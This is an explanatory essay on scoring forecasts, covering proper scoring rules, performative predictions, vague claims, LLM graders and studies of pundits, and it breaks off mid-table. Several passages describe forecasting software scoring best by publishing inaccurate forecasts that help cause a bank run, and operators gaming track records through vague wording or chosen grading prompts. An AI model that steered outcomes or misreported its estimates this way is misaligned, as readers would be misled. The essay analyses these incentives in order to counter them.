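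| Forecaster | Brier score on the ten wars | Brier score on all 100 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.478 | 0.068 |
| Always says 10% | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| Always says 90% | 0.010 | 0.730 |

Lower scores are better, so someone who looked only at the wars would choose the forecaster who always says 90%. The skilled forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has the best score overall, but would have to explain to an inquiry why they gave two of the wars a 2.5% chance.

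Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" had the same information but always predicted far too high. Across all outcomes, the first forecaster had an average log penalty of 1.22, against 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.88 against 2.30. The reversal disappeared when the outcomes were easy to predict, because a good forecaster then saw the extreme cases coming. The effect is therefore strongest for events that are hard to predict, such as wars and financial crises.

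A milder version of the mistake is to count the disasters more heavily than the quiet periods. If each war counts *w* times as much as each peaceful outcome, a forecaster who believes the chance of war is *p* gets the best expected score by reporting

wp/(wp + 1 − p)

If a system's actual estimate of the chance of war is 10%, and forecasts count ten times as much when war breaks out, the system gets its best expected score by reporting about 53%. The score is no longer proper, because reporting the actual estimate no longer gives the best expected score, although the scorekeeper may only have meant to reward foresight about important events.

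Scorekeepers can safely give important events more weight. They can decide before the outcome is known to count every question about war ten times, whether or not war breaks out. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give more weight to high thresholds for every forecast. In their simulation, the well-informed forecaster ranked first again under these scores. But the scores rarely detected differences between forecasters more reliably than the ordinary log score did, so their main use is to show how well a system forecasts the outcomes readers fear.

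Grouping cases by what the forecaster said is also safe. An evaluator can take all the crises that a system gave a 90% chance of becoming wars and count how many did. For the forecaster in the table who always says 90%, the count is ten out of 100. This count requires the false alarms as well as the hits, so the forecaster's dilemma is a reason to keep complete track records and to be wary of the ones most people remember, which consist of the disasters a forecaster predicted or missed.

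### Forecasts that change the event

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That is safe for rain but not for a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to take out their savings. If the newspaper publishes a probability *r*, the chance of a run becomes

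f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The table applies this formula to five possible forecasts.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of the forecasts are accurate once readers have reacted to them: 10%, 60% and 90%. Publishing any of these would be honest, although 10% would probably leave the bank standing and 90% would probably destroy it. But publishing 100% earns the best expected score, even though that forecast is inaccurate and makes a run more likely than any of the honest ones would.

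The earlier formula for the expected Brier score, (r − p)² + p(1 − p), shows why. Normally the forecaster can't affect the second part, but here the chance of the event, *p*, depends on the forecast. When the software announces that a run is certain, it adds a small error in the first part (0.003) but reduces the second from 0.090 to 0.051.

A forecast does not need this much influence to distort the incentive. Suppose that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of the event by *s* points, where *s* is less than a half. Unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, the expected Brier score is lowest where

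r − f(r) = s(r − 0.5)

Suppose 80% would be an accurate forecast of an event after publication, and *s* is 0.2. The best-scoring forecast is then 90%, even though publishing it raises the chance of the event to only 82%. Publishing 90% rather than 80% improves the expected score from 0.160 to 0.154. When publication makes the event less likely, as a warning might, the best-scoring forecast is too cautious.

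Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly general conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that keep the error as small as desired, but these rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

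Other remedies change how the forecaster learns rather than how it is scored. Oesterheld and colleagues show that software loses its incentive to steer events if it adjusts each forecast to fit the outcome while treating the outcome as fixed. In the bank example, software that starts at 50% and repeatedly corrects itself to match readers' reactions drifts down to 10%, while software that starts at 75% drifts up to 90%. Both forecasts end up accurate, but the starting point determines how likely the bank is to survive. A prediction market with many small traders also settles close to an accurate forecast, because no single trader can move the outcome much.

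Competition between forecasters may also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each possible action and then chooses one. A single forecaster can gain by misleading the decision-maker. When several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, a forecaster gains little by making the outcome easier to predict, because its rivals' forecasts improve too.

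The danger from today's systems is probably smaller than the bank example suggests. Software trained on questions that have already resolved can't improve its score by influencing the outcomes. Most published forecasts also have too few readers to affect a war or a central bank's decisions. The risk would grow if many people relied on the same system, or if developers began training systems on the results of forecasts the public had seen.

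Elections provide some experimental evidence on whether readers react to forecasts. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed some people a candidate's chance of winning and others the candidate's expected share of the vote. These numbers can look very different. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about who would win, and many confused the two figures. The researchers also ran a game in which voting cost the players money, and lopsided chances of winning made players less likely to vote.

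The experiments used a game with small payments, which leaves out duty, habit and party loyalty, so they can't show how many votes a real forecast changes. They do suggest that a forecast could weaken the candidate it favours if confident supporters stay at home. A sound 84% forecast would then look slightly worse in the track record than it should.

Warnings about wars and famines can lead people to prevent the events they predict. If a system gives a famine a 70% chance and the warning prompts aid agencies to prevent it, the forecast counts as an error even though it was useful. An operator with enough readers could measure such effects by withholding a random selection of forecasts until their deadlines had passed. If events happened about as often after withheld forecasts as after published ones with the same probability, publication probably made little difference. Withholding a famine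 warning would be hard to justify, so the method suits only questions where nobody needs the forecast before the deadline.

### The authority of forecasts

Some critics, including the philosopher Carissa Véliz, object less to particular scores than to the influence that forecasting has acquired. Harford quotes Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, a 2026 book about prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. On this view, a powerful company's excellent track record could reflect control as well as insight. The bank example illustrates her concern on a small scale, since the software gets its best score by helping to cause the run. Véliz's argument is a reason to ask who owns a forecasting system and what else the owner can influence. It applies much less to a hobbyist's bot on Metaculus, which cannot make its forecasts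 come true.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Beyond the Forecast* (2026) that scoring leaves out most of the important choices, which come before anyone makes a forecast, when people decide what to count and how to grade it. After that, the metric largely determines the method, a trap he calls "metrical determinism". Foster's coin-tossing rule is an extreme example, because it uses only the forecaster's past errors to pick whatever probability will satisfy the test. A system trained on yes-or-no questions with short deadlines will likewise become good at those, whether or not they are the questions a government should ask.

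Recht also thinks forecasting has a poor record where people most wanted it to work. He calls macroeconomic forecasting a failed post-war project and says epidemic forecasting failed during the COVID pandemic. He prefers to imagine what might go wrong and plan a response. His model is earthquake planning. Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake, but knowing roughly how often they strike is enough to write a building code.

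Harford similarly worries that handing the work to software loses part of the value of a planning exercise, which is that experts and decision-makers have to think through possible futures together. A minister who reads "35%" on a screen has not done that thinking. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

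Planning still requires probabilities. A health ministry with the budget to prepare for only three of ten possible emergencies has to judge which are more likely, and a building code depends on an estimate of how often earthquakes will happen. Recht's verdict on economic and epidemic forecasting also depends on track records, because people could see the failures only when forecasters had committed to figures in advance.

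## Whether vague claims can be scored

Many predictions in the news contain no figures. An automated news-forecasting system could keep an honest record of its numerical forecasts and still fill its briefings with warnings that never enter that record. Public scoring works well only if someone can turn such warnings into forecasts that can be scored, or at least stop an operator from benefiting from them.

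### Five ways to avoid a score

The table shows five invented sentences that an automated briefing might print, each of which escapes scoring in a different way.

| Problem | Sentence | Why nobody can score it properly |
|---|---|---|
| No probability | "Parliament will reject the budget on 12 March." | The system may have been 55% sure or 99% sure |
| No date | "There is a 70% chance that the central bank will give up its currency peg." | The prediction can come true but can never fail |
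| Undefined event | "There is an 80% chance that tensions in the strait will rise in March." | Nobody has fixed what counts as a rise |
| Condition that never comes true | "If the opposition boycotts the June election, there is a 60% chance of a general strike by August." | The opposition takes part, so the forecast has no outcome |
| Hedge | "The ceasefire could collapse this week." | The sentence fits either outcome |

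The budget prediction is the easiest to score, because a scorekeeper can at least count it as right or wrong. Treating it as a forecast of 100% would be harsh, though, since the log score would then give an infinite penalty for a single miss.

A probability can mean very different things if the forecast gives no date. If the currency peg has a steady 10% chance of ending each year, it has about a 5% chance of ending within six months and about a 70% chance of ending within eleven and a half years. A reader with a payment due in the summer would greatly overestimate the risk by applying the published 70% to that shorter period.

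If the opposition decides to take part, the conditional forecast adds nothing to the track record, even though it is precisely worded and its author is not to blame.

Real predictions often have several of these problems at once. The consultancy Eurasia Group argued in its list of top risks for 2025 that a dangerous lack of international leadership would "get a lot worse" that year, according to GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*. The claim has a deadline but no probability and no rule for what counts as worse.

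A scorekeeper can try to repair a vague claim by rewriting it so that it can be scored. For example, "Tensions in the strait could rise in the coming weeks" might become "There is a 65% chance that the two countries' coastguards will report at least three collisions or exchanges of fire in the strait between 1 and 31 March." But the forecaster never committed to the 65%, the dates, naval incidents as the measure, the threshold of three or the coastguards as the source.

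Those additions can decide the score, so it can depend as much on the person who rewrote the forecast as on the system that made it. If March brings two collisions, new trade sanctions and the recall of both ambassadors, most readers would probably agree that tensions rose. But the rewritten forecast resolves "no", for a squared gap of 0.42. With a threshold of two incidents, it would have resolved "yes", for a gap of 0.12.

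A prediction's author is much better placed to supply the missing details, and software can do so more easily than a busy columnist. An operator could, with little effort, have its system write a probability and resolution criteria for every prediction before publication. If the system gives very different probabilities each time it is asked to quantify the same "could", readers shouldn't infer much from the word.

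### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds.

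Kent then asked the colleagues on his board who had agreed to the wording what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the sentence together without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning.

No attack came in 1951. If a scorekeeper used the lowest of the board's figures, the warning's squared error would be 0.04. With Kent's own figure it would be 0.42, and with the highest it would be 0.64, so the same two words could be scored as an excellent forecast or a terrible one.

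Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, then decided that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. The lowest level, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take five.

Sherman Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" that hint at how likely an event is. Under this rule a hedge can be honest, since an analyst with no evidence about a secret decision may still have good reason to warn that it could go badly. But Kent also cautioned that too many trivial "possibles" would dull readers' attention, which is a danger with software that can produce hundreds of them a day.

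Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted the scheme. They argued that expressions such as "may well" convey a rough sense of the odds when a definite term would imply too much precision. They also pointed out that many readers would never notice that the terms had fixed meanings, and Kent reluctantly agreed.

Later research supports the poets' view of how people read such phrases. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported on a CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* cites a 2018 article by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, who surveyed the public about similar phrases. Most people's readings of "a real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%, the same range Kent had found among his colleagues.

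Publishing a glossary of probability words doesn't ensure that readers will understand them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns numerical meanings to its probability words, and the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understood them. In an experiment published in 2009, people who read sentences from the panel's reports took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the official definitions. In a later experiment across 24 countries, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word. An automated briefing should therefore include the number in the sentence.

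### Scoring words by tying them to numbers

A glossary is more useful to a scorekeeper, provided the forecasters adopted it before forecasting. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts this way. David Mandel gives examples in the magazine Policy Options. Analysts judged it "very unlikely" (1 in 10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months, and "almost certain" (9 in 10) that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance.

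Once each phrase had a number, Mandel and Barnes could score the forecasts like any others. They found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events they judged likely happened more often than the numbers implied, and events they judged unlikely happened less often. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in the outcomes, which *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes as much better than earlier research had found.

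The result shows that forecasts expressed in words can be good, and that an organisation can score its forecasts without publishing percentages. It doesn't show that the analysts would have beaten a simple rule. Both of Mandel's examples predict that little will change, which is often a safe forecast. The method would also fail on most punditry, because someone who assigned numbers to a columnist's adjectives years later would be guessing, much as Kent's colleagues were.

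Even a well-chosen glossary loses information. Under the US intelligence directive described earlier, "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%. A forecaster who correctly estimates one event at 56% and another at 79% has to use the same word for both. If a scorekeeper counts "likely" as the midpoint, 67.5%, each forecast's expected Brier score gets worse by 0.013.

If a forecaster's correct estimates are spread evenly across the "likely" range, the average loss is about 0.005. That is more than the 0.003 that separated Bridgewater's system from the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

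In research published in 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts use verbal categories instead of numbers. They took more than 760,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, rounded them to match various sets of verbal categories and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories that US analysts use. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short deadlines. It was larger for more skilled and better-trained forecasters, whose finer distinctions carried more information.

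Most automated systems already produce a number internally, so an operator who publishes only "likely" is hiding a more accurate forecast than the one it prints. The operator might do this to make the briefing easier to read, but it could print both. It may also choose "likely" because the word is easier to defend than "79%" if the event doesn't happen.

### Grading outlooks that give no odds

Every December, banks and risk consultancies publish outlooks for the coming year, and few of these give probabilities. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Erika Mouynes (2026) graded 135 outlooks from the past decade, published by 15 institutions including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, the consultancy Teneo and the International Monetary Fund. She used a public rubric, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently.

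Just 16% of the outlooks, or about 22, named the event that later moved markets. Only three calls explained how the event would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes also complains that many entries, such as "AI is a risk", are themes rather than forecasts.

Her method doesn't need probabilities because it scores whether an outlook mentioned an event, which a grader can check in almost any text. But mentioning an event is different from forecasting it. A list of 100 risks is more likely to include the one that happens than a list of five, even if the longer list's author knows less, and an automated system could easily name thousands. A fairer comparison would limit every forecaster to the same number of events, or make each assign probabilities totalling 100% to the events on its list and "something else".

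Picking the most important event afterwards also brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because a good forecaster may have had sound reasons to leave out an unlikely event.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 135, because the outlooks cover only ten years and all those for a given year are tested against the same events. If one surprise dominates the markets, a dozen or more institutions can miss it together. The 16% is decent evidence that readers of these outlooks seldom got a useful warning, but it is little evidence of which institution forecasts best.

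A second scorer can catch misreadings and careless grades, but any weakness in the rubric will affect both scorers' grades. Mouynes's *Fortune* article doesn't report how often the two scorers agreed. Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, also has a commercial interest, because she runs a geopolitical advisory firm that could gain customers if people lost faith in the big institutions' outlooks. The public rubric is a partial safeguard, since a sceptic can apply it to the same documents.

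Mouynes's claim that nobody had kept score of these outlooks before is true of independent counts across institutions, but some publishers grade themselves. Stratfor's *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) introduces a yearly scorecard that the company calls a "candid internal assessment" and offers to subscribers. Each year, GZERO Media reviews the list of risks published by its parent company, Eurasia Group. In both cases, the forecaster or a company it owns decides what the original words meant after seeing what happened.

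Using an LLM to score vague claims doesn't make the scoring independent. In January 2026 the writer Vikram Mansharamani asked an AI tool how well 11 years of his annual predictions had turned out. The reply began with the broad themes his lists had emphasised, and noted that each list looked five years ahead. A summary of themes doesn't count hits and misses, though it may be useful to a reader, and the predictions in the most recent lists still have plenty of time to come true.

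A publisher can make forecasts scorable without using percentages. Vigil Consilium's *Forecast register* (2026) lists 53 judgments about 2027, which the company froze in November 2026. Each has its own written rule for what will count as supported, partially supported or contradicted. A judgment becomes "unresolved" if the necessary evidence hasn't appeared within 90 days of its deadline. Vigil Consilium sells assessments and will do the grading itself, but an outsider can apply the same rules and compare the results.

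The "partially supported" category needs scrutiny because a generous scoring rule could make vague forecasts almost impossible to get wrong. For "tensions will rise", three incidents could count as full support and a single angry speech as partial support. Tetlock found that experts often excused their failed predictions as nearly right, and a loose middle category would give failed forecasts partial credit on the same grounds.

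### How software extracts and grades claims

Grading by hand is slow. The expert who checked 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes on each, even with help from AI. At that rate, checking all 1,499 of their questions would have taken about 325 hours. To grade old briefings, software has to find the predictions, select the ones it can judge, write resolution criteria for them and look up what happened.

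Finding predictions is the easiest part, at least in formulaic writing. *Numerical Claim Detection in Finance* (2024) describes a system that uses hand-written rules to find analysts' numerical predictions. Words such as "was" and "were" suggest that a sentence is about the past, while "project" used as a verb usually introduces a prediction. Two human annotators agreed 98.59% of the time. Political commentary is less regular, and a warning may be phrased as a question or a historical comparison.

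People agree much less about which claims can be judged at all. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) examined collections of claims used to test fact-checking software, including many that nobody could assess definitively. People disagreed roughly a quarter of the time about whether a claim belonged in that group. Most of the claims weren't forecasts, so the rate may be different for forecasts, but it suggests that two honest auditors could disagree about how much of a briefing can be scored. An LLM can also return a confident verdict on a claim that nobody could assess.

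Writing criteria to score a vague prediction can change what is being predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades public predictions about AI, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's well-known 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That rule tests whether AI displaced radiologists, as Hinton's advice implied it would. His stated reason was only that deep learning would outperform them, and software could have become better at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

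Two LLMs checked that verdict without seeing each other's answers, and they agreed. Their agreement is good evidence that the verdict follows from the ledger's rule, but very little evidence that the rule is the right one.

Another entry gives the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky a "hit" for predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the exchange behind that entry, Yudkowsky had committed only to a probability above 16%. Recording the forecast as a yes left out the probability, which a proper score would have used.

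Software can also write criteria that are too specific. Paleka and colleagues examined questions that LLMs had generated from news reports after the events. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They estimate that more than 90% of the questions in one dataset had this problem, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so an LLM that works backwards from them will tend to miss cases where nothing happened. Anyone who turns an old prediction into a forecast should therefore use only what was known on the day the prediction was published.

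Some ambiguous questions remain even after careful preparation. Outside experts reviewed 149 questions that had passed FutureSearch's clarity check, rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) for the last step, looking up the outcome. The questions they used had already passed the clarity check, so vague claims would probably produce more errors.

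The software also tended not to void questions that had no answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the resolving, would not have voided any. All five voids came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which settled disagreements. A grader with Gemini's tendency would be poorly suited to scoring a claim like "tensions rose", because it would tend to pick yes or no even when nobody can tell.

LLMs also struggle to establish that something did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or entities linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list under particular orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on search results, and the answer was in a database they would have had to query. A lack of news is good evidence that no one has invaded Greenland, but weak evidence that an obscure list hasn't changed.

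The prompt also affects the grading. Two copies of Gemini disagreed on 70 questions when given the same prompt, and on 100 to 102 when given different prompts. An operator that grades its own record could try several prompts and keep the one that produces the best score. Publishing the prompt before the deadlines pass would prevent this.

### Three policies for claims that nobody can score

Evaluations usually leave out unscoreable claims. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark built from Metaculus questions, excludes ambiguous questions and those with subjective resolutions. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because the models it tests don't write the questions and so can't avoid a bad score by making them vague.

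An operator that writes its own predictions can choose which ones to make vague. For example, a system might make 100 predictions a month, with 95% confidence in 40 of them and 60% confidence in the other 60. The table shows its expected Brier scores if those probabilities are right (lower is better). The last column uses a different policy, which gives each vague claim a score of 0.25, as if the system had said 50%.

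| What the operator publishes | Share that can be scored | Score with vague claims left out | Score with a 0.25 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear forecasts | 100% | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 40 clear forecasts, with the 60 hard ones worded vaguely | 40% | 0.048 | 0.169 |
| The same, plus 200 easy forecasts at 99% | 80% | 0.016 | 0.063 |

If the scorekeeper leaves out vague claims, the operator can cut its score by more than two-thirds just by making the hard predictions vague. The system forecasts no better than before, and its readers lose 60 usable forecasts.

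Reporting the share of claims that could be scored exposes the trick, because a reader who sees a score of 0.048 next to "40% scored" knows that most of the record is missing. The scorekeeper can also calculate the range of possible full scores, from 0.019 if all 60 vague predictions had been perfect to 0.619 if all had been as wrong as possible. The range would be wider for World Monitor, which has had a void rate of 74%.

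But an operator can raise the share by padding its record with easy forecasts, as in the last row. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". An operator could publish hundreds of forecasts like these. It could also merge several vague warnings into one sentence so that they count as a single claim.

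The default penalty of 0.25 removes the incentive to be vague, because an honest forecast of an event with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. If the penalty were only 0.10, a forecaster would expect a better score from being vague about anything with a probability between about 11% and 89%.

However, the penalty is weak for hard predictions, where it matters most. In the table, wording the 60 hard predictions vaguely raises the score only from 0.163 to 0.169, because an honest 60% forecast is expected to score almost as badly as a 50% one. That difference would matter little to an operator that thinks vague, dramatic claims attract more readers. Raising the penalty above 0.25 wouldn't help much, since the operator could attach "50%" to every warning and still score 0.25. It could also stop covering difficult subjects, which none of the three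 policies penalizes.

A system can also get around the penalty by adding easy forecasts that dilute it. A scorekeeper can reduce this problem by choosing the subjects in advance and comparing the system with a simple benchmark on each question, so that easy forecasts earn almost no credit.

Any penalty for vague claims gives whoever applies it a good deal of power. A hostile auditor could count every "could" in a briefing as a failed forecast, including those in quotations and background paragraphs. A friendly auditor could dismiss an alarming headline as rhetoric. The auditor should therefore label the claims when they are published, before anyone knows which ones will prove wrong.

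Forecasts should be exempt if they became unscoreable for reasons outside the operator's control, such as a government shutdown that delayed the figures they depended on. Conditional forecasts whose condition isn't met should also be exempt, but an operator could abuse this by attaching an unlikely condition to every hard prediction. To discourage this, a scorekeeper can require a forecast of the condition as well. If the system gives a boycott a 10% chance, and a general strike a 60% chance if there is a boycott, it should also give a 6% chance that both will happen. The 10% and 6% forecasts can be scored whether or not there is a boycott, but the 60% forecast can be scored only if there is one.

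## What studies of pundits show about forecasting without a score

Newspaper columnists and television commentators have never had to follow policies like these. They can word their predictions as vaguely as they like, and few editors check how a guest's last prediction turned out before inviting the guest back. Two studies measured how often such people are right, and economists have explained why someone whose career depends on their reputation may avoid stating the probability they actually believe.

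### Twenty years of expert predictions

Philip Tetlock published the larger study in 2005 as a book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They came from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock promised them anonymity, so his results describe what experts were willing to say in private. They may well have been bolder with an audience to impress.

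A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Some questions were in the expert's own field and others were outside it. Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives a total of about 29,000 predictions. The two totals are probably compatible, because one answer to a three-outcome question contains three probabilities.

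The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but hardly better, if at all, than well-informed people from other fields. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules that extended recent trends beat the experts, and statistical models beat them by more. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't happen, according to a review on Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* page.

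The forecasters did poorly partly because they gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, says in its notes on the book that specialists did this more than non-specialists. News reports are mostly about change, so software that forecasts from them could have the same bias. An auditor can check for it by comparing the system's score with that of a rule that always predicts no change.

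The psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues found something similar in 2023. Teams of social scientists forecast measures such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, and on average did no better than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of the general public. Unlike Tetlock, Grossmann's group found that scientists with expertise in a topic did somewhat better on it.

### What the chimpanzee comparison means

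The book is best known for the claim that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. The "chimp" in Tetlock's comparison gave every outcome the same probability instead of picking one at random, which makes it harder to beat than it sounds. The table shows four invented forecasters answering three-outcome questions. Each score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the actual results for all three outcomes, so lower is better.

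| Forecaster | Average score |
|---|---|
| Picks an outcome at random and gives it 100% | 1.33 |
| Gives the favourite 100% and is right 60% of the time | 0.80 |
| Gives every outcome a one-in-three chance | 0.67 |
| Gives the same favourite 60% and the others 20% each | 0.56 |

A forecaster who always claims certainty and is right 60% of the time picks the right outcome nearly twice as often as chance, yet scores worse than the equal-odds rule. Tying with that rule would require being right two-thirds of the time. A group of experts who barely beat this benchmark may therefore know a good deal but overstate how sure they are.

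Accuracy also varied widely around the average. Tetlock and Gardner's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* describes the chimp as a baseline that some people can't beat, which implies that others can. According to Neward's notes on *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner, experts found it easiest to beat chance on questions about one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance on longer-range questions. Farnam Street's *The Truth Is That Prediction Is Hard, Often Impossible* quotes an article co-written by Tetlock that puts most experts only marginally ahead of the chimps at five years.

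### Hedgehogs, foxes and television

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explain most events with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and accept ambiguity "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, but both groups did worse than the simple rules.

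Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Someone who can imagine many futures may assign too high a probability to each. Software that builds forecasts from scenarios could make the same mistake, although its developer can rescale the probabilities automatically.

The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident. In "Quantifying the Unquantifiable," the book's opening chapter, Tetlock describes a "perversely inverse relationship" between good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits. The correlation doesn't show whether producers choose overconfident guests or fame makes people overconfident, but either way viewers get an unrepresentative sample of experts.

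In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident. He recalled that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the most overconfident gave her as much as 98%. When she lost, both forecasts would simply have counted as wrong on television, but the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.49 for the 70% forecast and 0.96 for the 98% one.

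Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a partial defence of hedgehogs. Tschoegl, who spent six years in Tokyo as a bank economist, noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters. In line with this practice, the reviewers suggest, as a rule of thumb, consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then using the average as the forecast and the spread as a measure of risk. A hedgehog can then be useful even if usually wrong. This defence works for professional clients who hear from all six, but someone who watches one commentator or reads one automated briefing has no spread from which to judge risk.

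Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, is surprised that anyone expected experts to forecast well. He sees expertise as knowing facts, not as having a reliable way to turn them into predictions. Tetlock partly agrees. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures. But many of them also act as if they were good at forecasting.

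### Explaining away a miss

Experts whose forecasts turned out wrong had several ways to avoid admitting error. They could argue that they had almost been right. For example, those who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, in which hardliners briefly seized power. Experts could also say that only the timing was wrong and the event was still to come.

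Tetlock's opening chapter describes similar arguments among supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some said that the missing weapons of mass destruction would still turn up. Others conceded that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but called this the right mistake to make. Collins notes that many experts also misremembered their forecasts, later claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

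These defences are sometimes fair. In 1995 the people of Quebec voted against separating from Canada by 50.6% to 49.4%. A forecaster who had given separation an 80% chance would have a squared gap of 0.64, the same as if the separatists had lost by a landslide. The remedy is to ask in advance for a forecast of the vote share, which gives credit for a near miss without relying on the forecaster's account. When Tetlock rescored the experts with allowances for their excuses, the difference between hedgehogs and foxes narrowed, but only very generous allowances could eliminate it.

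### Columnists and commentators in the 2008 election

Tetlock chose the questions his experts answered, but in 2011 five students at Hamilton College in New York State graded predictions that people had chosen to make in public. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues picked at random from 56 widely read columnists and frequent guests on the Sunday political talk shows, ending up with 26 who had each made at least five testable predictions. For most of them, the students reviewed up to 20 columns or broadcasts from September 2007 to December 2008.

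The students rated the wording of each prediction from 1 (cannot happen) to 5 (will happen), using a dictionary of phrases they had compiled. A 3 meant the speaker had hedged. Two students coded each person separately and then agreed on a final list. They calculated each person's score by subtracting wrong predictions from right ones, dividing by the total and multiplying by ten. The last row of the table adds up the results for all 26 people.

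| | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score (−10 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman, columnist | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Nancy Pelosi, politician | 20 | 3 | 4 | 6.3 |
| George Will, columnist | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 |
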